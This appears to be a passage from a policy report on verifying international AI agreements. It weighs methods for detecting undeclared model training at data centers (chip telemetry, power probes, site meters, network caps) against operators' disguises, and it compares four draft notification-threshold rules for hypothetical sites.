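Monitoring also covers only the sites that have sensors. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, separates completeness (accounting for every chip that could train a model) from correctness (confirming that operators use the known chips as declared). Sensors inside a declared site help only with correctness. An unreported inference site just below the higher threshold would have no sensors, so the parties could make that threshold depend on monitoring only if they identified such sites before they opened. Parshall's subject is hidden chips, so this conclusion about notification is an extrapolation.

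### Signals that chips already report

Workload classification uses measurements of a chip to work out whether it is training, doing inference or doing something else. When Ansari reviewed the method in April 2026, nobody had tested it systematically against operators who disguise their work. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine signals that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. A program read the signals once a second without slowing the chip or looking at the model or its data.

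Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, about half of them disguised as other work. Another 352 were inference, and the rest included scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Software calculated 166 figures for each short window of a recording, including the average power and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. Changes over time matter because a snapshot can be misleading. In a separate test on an H100, 35% of the non-training set-ups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training.

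The classifier is a random forest, a program that builds hundreds of decision trees from labeled examples and combines their votes. For each new window, it outputs a probability that the chip is training, and the user chooses the minimum probability that sets off an alarm. An inspector looking for secret training would choose a low minimum and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company that doesn't want to accuse its customers would choose a higher one.

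With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Once it had examples of a particular way to disguise training, it caught that disguise every time. Inspectors won't know every disguise in advance, so the more useful test was on a family of disguises left out of the examples. Detection fell to 43% in the hardest case, a light form of fine-tuning whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

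That result matters less if the agreement limits only large training runs. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training spread over several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, including kinds of disguise that were not in its training data. But their largest test machine had only eight chips.

### Who controls the sensor

All these figures assume that the readings are genuine, but on current chips the readings pass through software that the operator controls. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's method would need a tamper-resistant way to read the signals, a secure channel to the inspector, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Until chips have these protections, the 98% figure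 is more relevant to a cloud company monitoring its customers than to a state monitoring a rival.

Monfared and colleagues propose sending chips timed puzzles instead. A chip that is busy with other work answers late, and the inspector doesn't have to trust the chip's software. But a late answer shows only that the chip is busy, which is normal at an inference site.

An inspector can also bring a sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, at ten million readings per second. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update, when the chip mostly waits for memory.

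Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. It caught the fourth, again a light form of fine-tuning, only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the figure may be too high for new ones. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69%, so the slowest took more than three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

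### What a 3% false-positive rate means for a whole site

Suppose an inspector applies Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to the illustrative site of 50,000 H100-equivalents, which holds about 20,000 GB200 chips, and that all of them are doing honest inference. In each 30-second window, the classifier would wrongly flag

20,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 612 chips

A day has 2,880 such windows, so the inspector would receive nearly 1.8 million false flags.

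The obvious remedy is to wait for repeated flags. If every window were an independent 3% chance, an honest chip would produce six flags in a row with a probability of

0.0306^6 ≈ 8 × 10^−10

If the inspector grouped the windows into sixes, the whole site would then cause a false alarm about once every four months.

However, repeated readings are not independent. A chip often does the same job from one minute to the next, so a classifier that mistakes the job for training once will probably do so again. The 3% rate could mean that the classifier wrongly flags each chip occasionally, or that it wrongly flags the same 600 chips all day because they run an unusual model. Thousands of chips may also run copies of the same model, so the classifier can repeat the same error across the site. The windows in the study also shared data, because a new 30-second window began every 15 seconds.

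Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that one of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers labeled every window of a small model reading prompts as training. Another version made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one case of hidden training. An honest site that mainly reads long prompts could therefore constantly trigger false alarms under the first version, while the second might miss a violation.

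Training can also be missed because the classifier's results for different chips are not independent. If all the chips in a run do the same disguised job, a classifier with a 43% chance of catching each one may catch nearly all of them or hardly any, so even a run on thousands of chips could escape detection. Inspectors should therefore measure error rates for each kind of job, and test the classifier on the site's own inference software before they rely on it.

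### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson tested a different approach, which checks whether a chip is doing what the operator declared. Inspectors first record the electrical current the chip draws during each permitted kind of work. A program then flags anything that looks different from those recordings, without needing examples of training.

The test used one H200, a small model and 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor raised an alarm when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day. But one alarm is far too few to establish a rate, and the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours.

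An alarm from this monitor shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The cause might be training, a scientific calculation or a mistake in the declaration. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but is not itself a finding of guilt. At a data center, inspectors could ask the operator for an explanation, compare it with the job records and repeat some of the declared work. The other parties would have grounds to treat the declaration as false only if the explanation failed.

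The approach depends on good initial recordings. If they leave out a permitted kind of work, the monitor raises constant alarms, which inspectors will notice. If they accidentally include training, the monitor may miss later training with no sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later test the monitor with known training. They should also record on several days, because with recordings from a single session, the monitor falsely flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Commercial sites change models and software often, and Kimpson did not test how much extra recording that would require.

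None of these methods would expose a site that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning, because its chips are doing inference. Ansari also warns that the physical differences between training and inference may shrink as the two kinds of work become more alike.

### Power patterns at the level of a site

One meter on the main power supply would be much cheaper than 20,000 probes. The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a nearly constant load for days or months, broken by sudden drops, while inference load follows users' daily and weekly habits. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) draws a similar contrast. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) also reports daily and weekly patterns, based on a whole-site simulation that used measurements of real servers.

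A daily pattern in a site's load is weak evidence of what the site does. An operator that trains models at night, as DeepSeek has done, would keep the load up while users sleep. A site that did only inference would also have a steady load if it produced synthetic data around the clock.

The faster rhythm of a large training run, whose power rises and falls about once a second, is more promising. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) suggests that inference may cause smaller swings, since fewer servers work in step. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) offers some evidence from a real grid, where a year of measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion shows data-center load rising and falling about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook this for a grid stability problem.

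Dominion's record shows that repeating patterns in computing can show up on the grid, but it doesn't test whether a meter can distinguish training from inference. Cheerla and Yogarathnam caution that a meter at the grid connection cannot always show why a load changed. They also cite a study that could not confirm the power signatures of real facilities without private data from the operators.

The most direct test so far is a simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which modeled a site running either one dominant training job or inference, alongside smaller jobs. The method tracks the rhythm of training in the site's power draw, even as that rhythm speeds up or slows down. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training with a 1% false-alarm rate. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second,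 whereas the commercial smart meters Parshall describes record every 15 minutes or every hour.

A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at each site, which a small team could investigate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93 to 267% more computation to get the same result with the disguise.

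These are good results for such a simple instrument, but they come from simulated power data. The method detects a regular rhythm, so other equipment with a similar cycle can also trigger it. It also assumes that all the chips in the main run are synchronized. Groups of chips that train separately for minutes at a time, as in DiLoCo, would not share one rhythm across the site, and the simulation did not include them.

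An honest operator might remove the one-second power rhythm of training anyway. *EasyRider* (2026) presents a power supply for server racks that spreads a sudden 80% drop in power over 30 seconds or more, which would probably make the rhythm very faint when measured from the grid. Utilities are giving operators reasons to buy such equipment. Southern Company, for example, limits swings at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second to 10 megawatts, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, and most training rhythms fall in that range. A smooth power curve is therefore poor evidence that a site does only inference. Inspectors would have to place their meters between the energy storage and the chips, which may mean inside every rack.

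### What inspectors would install and operators would disclose

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat workload classification as a supplement to stronger methods because it is too coarse to verify compliance alone. They suggest one sensor per chip for precise results, or one per rack if the parties accept larger errors. The 20,000-chip site would need 20,000 sensors or, at 72 chips per rack, about 280. Inspectors would also need cameras and sealed enclosures to detect tampering with the equipment.

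Baker and colleagues also discuss network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Unlike a network cap, a tap lets inspectors see what the data contains. The strongest taps would require engineers to redesign hardware close to the chips, and the operator would have to leave the data unencrypted or share the key.

In the most thorough check, inspectors would repeat samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides can guard. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how many hidden operations inspectors could not rule out, as a share of what the chips could do at their declared precision. With power readings alone, the worst case on Nvidia A100s was 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster, less precise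 number format. It fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions and the operator accepted further restrictions.

At a site of 49,000 H100-equivalents, 5.9% is about 2.9 × 10^18 operations per second. If all of them went into training, the hidden work would pass 10^24 FLOP in four days and 10^26 FLOP in a little over 13 months. Even the strictest version of this check would therefore allow large violations of the lowest proposed training limit to go undetected, but it could help enforce the higher one. The estimate is rough because it applies results from A100s to newer chips.

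Each check requires a different amount of access:

| Check | What inspectors need on site | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in signals | Tamper-resistant monitoring on every chip | Continuous readings from each chip |
| Current probes with a classifier | Probes on the chips' power cables | Physical access and examples of normal inference |
| Comparison with declared work | The same probes and witnessed recordings | A list of every kind of work, with updates |
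| Site or rack meters | Fast meters on the chips' side of any energy storage | Wiring plans and the location of energy storage |
| Repeating declared work | Power sensors and a trusted cluster | Models, data, code and job records, under confidentiality rules |

The check in the last row would have operators disclose their most valuable secrets, but the sensor data in the other rows can be sensitive too. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals to reconstruct the structure and weights of AI models. The parties would therefore have to agree on who may see the raw measurements, and an automatic system might share only its alarms instead.

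They would also have to agree on the equipment before the site opens. Sensors are easiest to fit while builders are installing the racks, and inspectors can't witness the first recordings if the operator has already moved on to other work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare the building with its plans during construction, as nuclear inspectors do. They could look for hidden rooms or cables that would let an operator run chips out of the sensors' reach.

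## Four threshold rules applied to the same planned sites

How much other states learn in advance depends heavily on the wording of the threshold. To compare four versions, suppose that one state plans 15 AI data centers with 424,000 H100-equivalents between them:

| Planned site | H100-equivalents | Declared use | Network between pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training campus | 120,000 | Training | Full |
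| One inference campus | 80,000 | Inference | Full |
| One inference campus | 80,000, in 625 pods of 128 | Inference | Verified cap |
| Twelve city sites | 12,000 each | Inference | Ordinary, no cap |

The sites are invented, but none is unusually large for late 2026. Each campus of 80,000 H100-equivalents would need 56 to 80 megawatts for its computing equipment, while Epoch AI puts the largest current site by power, New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts. A city site of 12,000 H100-equivalents would need 8 to 12 megawatts, which is similar to the sites in a real project. The American Public Power Association reports that the Electric Power Research Institute is working with Nvidia and two other companies to study inference data centers of 5 to 20 megawatts at or near utility substations.

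Suppose also that an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and requires six months' notice before a covered site opens. The four rules, also written for this comparison, give these results:

| Rule | Notification threshold (H100-equivalents) | Notices | Capacity reported | Capacity unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 for every site | 15 | 424,000 | 0 |
| B | 10,000 for training, 100,000 for declared inference | 1 | 120,000 | 304,000 |
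| C | 10,000, or 100,000 with a verified network cap | 14 | 344,000 | 80,000 |
| C, if the city sites accept caps | As above | 2 | 200,000 | 224,000 |
| D | 10,000 for every site, with a shorter form for declared inference | 15 | 424,000 | 0 |

The two thresholds are loosely based on existing proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten list one that would prohibit computing rates above 10^19 operations per second (about 10,000 H100s) and another that would set the limit at 10^20 (about 100,000 H100s).

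### Rule A: one threshold for every site

> Each Party shall notify the other Parties at least six months before an AI data center opens on its territory, or an existing site expands or converts to AI, if the completed site will exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The operator only needs to know how many chips of each type it plans to install. The clause counts the completed site because companies often build in phases. In Epoch AI's records, Google's Pryor (North) site had 18,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and 310,000 in May 2026. If the parties counted only the chips running on opening day, they could badly underestimate such a site.

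Switching a site from inference to training does not require notice, because the threshold is the same for both, but converting it from ordinary computing to AI does. Meta's Prometheus site opened as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's records show no AI capacity there in September 2025 and 410,000 H100-equivalents by mid-January 2026. A rule that applied only to new buildings would not have required notice of this conversion.

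The closest American counterpart is a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the bill would cover every data center with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it is used for AI. Operators of new sites would have to report 180 days before opening. Negligently failing to report could cost an operator up to $50,000 a day, and knowingly failing to report up to $100,000. The bill would also override confidentiality agreements that block the required disclosures, which matters because landlords and utilities often hold some of the information. Operators would report water, electricity and backup power, but not chips. King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

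The burden of Rule A depends mostly on the length of the form. Fifteen notices would take 135 hours if each took nine hours, as the EIA expects for its survey, or about 5,000 hours if each took 333, which BIS estimated per company in 2024 for its much broader questions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, objected in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) that BIS's figure "vastly underestimates" the work. The number of notices is also an imperfect measure of burden, because a company that owned all 12 city sites could report them in one filing.

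Rule A's main weakness is that officials receive 15 similar notices and are not told when an inference site starts training. They might overlook the fully networked campus among the city sites. The number of notices worldwide should still be manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, including those that don't do AI. They caution that it is probably an undercount, and the industry has grown a lot since.

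### Rule B: a higher threshold for declared inference

> The threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents for a site where anyone will train AI models, and 100,000 for a site that the operator undertakes to use only for inference. Each Party shall give six months' notice before anyone trains at a site that used the higher threshold.

Under Rule B, the operator must decide before construction what it will do with the chips, and the parties must agree on what counts as training. The draft treaty text on If Anyone Builds It would count even large searches over training settings as training if they update a model's weights. BIS's 2024 proposal was less clear, and CCIA asked the agency to list the activities companies would not have to report.

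For sites that mix training and inference, a rule also needs to define how to measure each use's share. The tax section of Warner's bill applies to data centers where AI accounts for at least 20% of use, but King & Spalding point out that the bill does not define how to calculate that share. An operator could get a different figure depending on whether it counted floor space, electricity or chip-hours. Rule B would have the same problem if it allowed a small amount of training at inference sites.

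Operators would spend the least time on this rule, since only the training campus needs a notice. But the other parties would learn nothing about 72% of the planned capacity. The fully networked inference campus could train a very large model. At 40% utilization, its output over 90 days would be

80,000 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Lucid Computing cites a utilization of 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3 405B training run, so the 40% is realistic. The campus would pass the agreement's limit in about 37 days. In 90 days it would do half as much computation as xAI's Grok 4 training run, the largest known to Epoch AI.

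Omitting the 12 city sites is just as serious. Each could pass 10^26 FLOP alone in about eight months. If they trained one model together using the low-communication methods described earlier, and the losses grew with the number of groups as in past experiments, they would match a single cluster of about 89,000 H100-equivalents. Together they would pass 10^26 FLOP in roughly 33 days, about as fast as the networked campus.

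Other states might not find these sites independently. Epoch AI's public database mainly covers sites planned for about 100 megawatts or more, so it could omit even the campuses with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images can usually reveal sites this large, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Rule B would therefore stop requiring notices in the size range where states most need them.

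Real data centers fall in this range too. In Epoch AI's records, 15 of the 37 sites with AI chips installed by the end of May 2026 had fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Seven were due to grow past that size. The other eight would not need a notice if their operators declared them for inference.

A high threshold could also affect the parties unequally. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 report that puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest by computing power. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected for July, Horinger has about 77,000. China could then keep a major site off the list by declaring it for inference, while the largest American sites would have to be reported whether they were declared for training or inference.

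The change-of-use sentence in the clause works only if the operator obeys it, since the networked campus could start training within days. Drafters would also need a rule for when an operator stops training. The Uptime Institute (2026) notes that training infrastructure can be repurposed only for inference, so many old training sites will probably end up serving users. If these sites were removed from the list, an operator could file a new declaration to hide a site that other states had been watching.

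### Rule C: a higher threshold for a verified network cap

> The threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents. It rises to 100,000 if inspectors confirm before the site opens that no pod exceeds 128 H100-equivalents, that the total data rate into or out of each pod cannot exceed 1 megabit per second, and that the operator has accepted continuous monitoring. Each Party shall give six months' notice before anyone loosens or removes a cap.

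This rule adapts the test that Scher and Thiergart propose for deciding which sites to monitor. It requires the most information before construction. The operator has to decide on the pod size, the network design and where the monitoring equipment will go, and the parties have to agree on an exception for loading models.

Only the capped campus goes unreported. Its 625 pods can't efficiently combine their work while the cap is in place, and each is far too small to reach 10^26 FLOP alone. The exemption would be much less safe under the stricter draft treaty, because each pod could pass the treaty's limit on further training of existing models within weeks. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so the operator would have many powerful models to start from.

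If the city sites also accept caps, the number of notices falls from 14 to two, but their operators have little reason to do so. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that simple monitoring and limiting software would take engineers a couple of person-weeks and need no capital spending. That is roughly 80 hours of work, far more than the nine hours the form takes, and the operator could easily falsify the readings. A cap that a rival state would trust also needs secure equipment, cameras and inspectors. The strict limits would rule out some efficient ways of serving large models and make the chips much less useful for research.

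By itself, an exemption from notice is therefore a weak incentive to accept a cap. Operators might accept a cap if it also spared them more intrusive checks, such as rerunning samples of their work on a trusted cluster. Without that benefit, 14 notices is the more realistic result.

The exemption also saves less paperwork than it appears to in the table, because the operator still has to show inspectors the site and its network design before the site opens. If the inspectors work for an international body, the operator has in effect given that body a longer notice than Rule A requires. If they work only for the host government, the other parties must rely on what that government tells them.

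The exemption fails most seriously if a state removes the caps, which could take less than a day where the network is already fast. The caps could also be loosened gradually, because companies will ask for more bandwidth as their products change. Lucid Computing calculates that raising its own cap from 1 to 10 gigabits per second would make it only a tenth as effective at slowing training. An exemption could become much weaker this way without any change in the notification threshold.

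### Rule D: one threshold and two forms

> Each Party shall give six months' notice of every AI data center above 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the operator commits to using the site only for inference, the notice need only state the site's location, operator, opening date, number and type of chips, and network capacity between pods. The Party shall supply the full information six months before anyone trains AI models there.

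Under Rule D, every large site goes on the list, and the operator's declaration determines how many questions the operator must answer. BIS proposed a similar sequence in the Federal Register in 2024. Companies would have emailed a notification, then had 30 days to answer the detailed questions BIS sent back. A company with nothing new to report would only have had to confirm that. CCIA wanted a simple confirmation for clusters that a company had already reported and was still operating unchanged, which would suit inference sites well.

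Before construction, the operator needs to know its chip order, main network design and planned use. For the 15 sites, one full notice at 333 hours and 14 short ones at nine hours would take

333 + (14 × 9) = 459 hours

This is less than a tenth of the work Rule A requires with the full form. If Rule A used the short form for everyone, it would take less time than Rule D, but the other parties would have fewer details about the training campus.

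The short form includes the network because the form is meant to reveal capacity that the declaration may understate. If it listed only a location and a total number of chips, the two 80,000-chip campuses would look the same. With the network included, officials could see that one campus could begin a large training run soon after opening, while the other could not as long as its cap stayed in place. They could then send inspectors to the first campus or ask for more details.

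If an operator falsely declares that a site will do only inference, the other parties won't get the promised six months' warning of training under Rule D, just as they wouldn't under Rule B. But under Rule D they would already know the site's location and size, and how quickly its operator could convert it. The rule therefore limits what a state can gain from a false declaration, though it can't prevent one.

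It also reveals commercially sensitive information about more sites than Rules B and C do. CCIA objected to submitting such information by email and asked for explicit protection from public-records requests, even though only the company's own government would have received it. Companies would presumably want stronger protection, such as rounded chip counts, before their government shared notices with a rival.

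### Moving the inference threshold

Rule B's poor result depends partly on the choice of 100,000. If the inference threshold moves and the training threshold stays at 10,000, the same 15 sites give the following results:

| Inference threshold | Notices | Unreported H100-equivalents | Sites not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 304,000 | Both inference campuses and all city sites |
| 75,000 | 3 | 144,000 | All city sites |
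| 50,000, as in the earlier examples | 3 | 144,000 | All city sites |
| 15,000 | 3 | 144,000 | All city sites |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0 | None |

A threshold of 75,000 would reveal the fully networked campus with only two extra notices. Lowering it to 15,000 would make no difference, because the plan contains no sites between 12,000 and 80,000. All the remaining unreported capacity is in the city sites, and including them would add 12 notices.

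An operator could redesign its sites once it knew the threshold. Under a threshold of 50,000 chips, it could replace the 80,000-chip campus with two sites of 40,000 and report neither. If training across two sites reduces their combined efficiency by about an eighth, as the earlier pattern roughly implies, the two sites could still pass 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. A threshold of 50,000 is therefore less of an improvement over 100,000 than the table suggests if an operator is willing to divide its chips.

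### If the agreement is about inference capacity

The comparison changes if the parties want to know how many copies of a model each state can run. They would have few existing laws to draw on. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews rules that set thresholds in training compute, such as the EU AI Act, and finds that none imposes a duty on inference.

At the earlier benchmark rate for Nvidia's GB300 chips, these are the numbers of AI agents that the unreported sites could run at once:

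| Rule | Agents at unreported sites |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 6.9 million |
| C | 1.8 million |
| C, if the city sites accept caps | 5.1 million |
| D | 0 |

Rule B now fails completely, because it leaves out every inference site in the plan. Rule C's exemption is no longer justified either, because the capped campus could run about as many agents as the uncapped one if each copy fits inside a pod. Each operator that accepts a cap would remove more inference capacity from the list.

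The parties may not be able to settle this question permanently. Scher and Thiergart warn that international coordination may later have to focus on inference or post-training. If that happened, the parties would need to find all the inference sites that Rules B and C had excused. They could reduce the problem by making any exemption expire after two years unless they renewed it, but an operator that had built its site around a cap would probably object.

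Rules A and D would still list every site, although Rule D would require the least information about the sites that now matter most. The parties could swap its two forms and require inference sites to report their memory, the largest model they could serve and the expected number of tokens per second. This information would also make up for the H100-equivalent's weakness as a measure of inference capacity. For example, a site with 80,000 H200s has 76% more memory than one with 80,000 H100s, but the same number of H100-equivalents. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Drafters could consider a similar measure for a threshold based on inference capacity.
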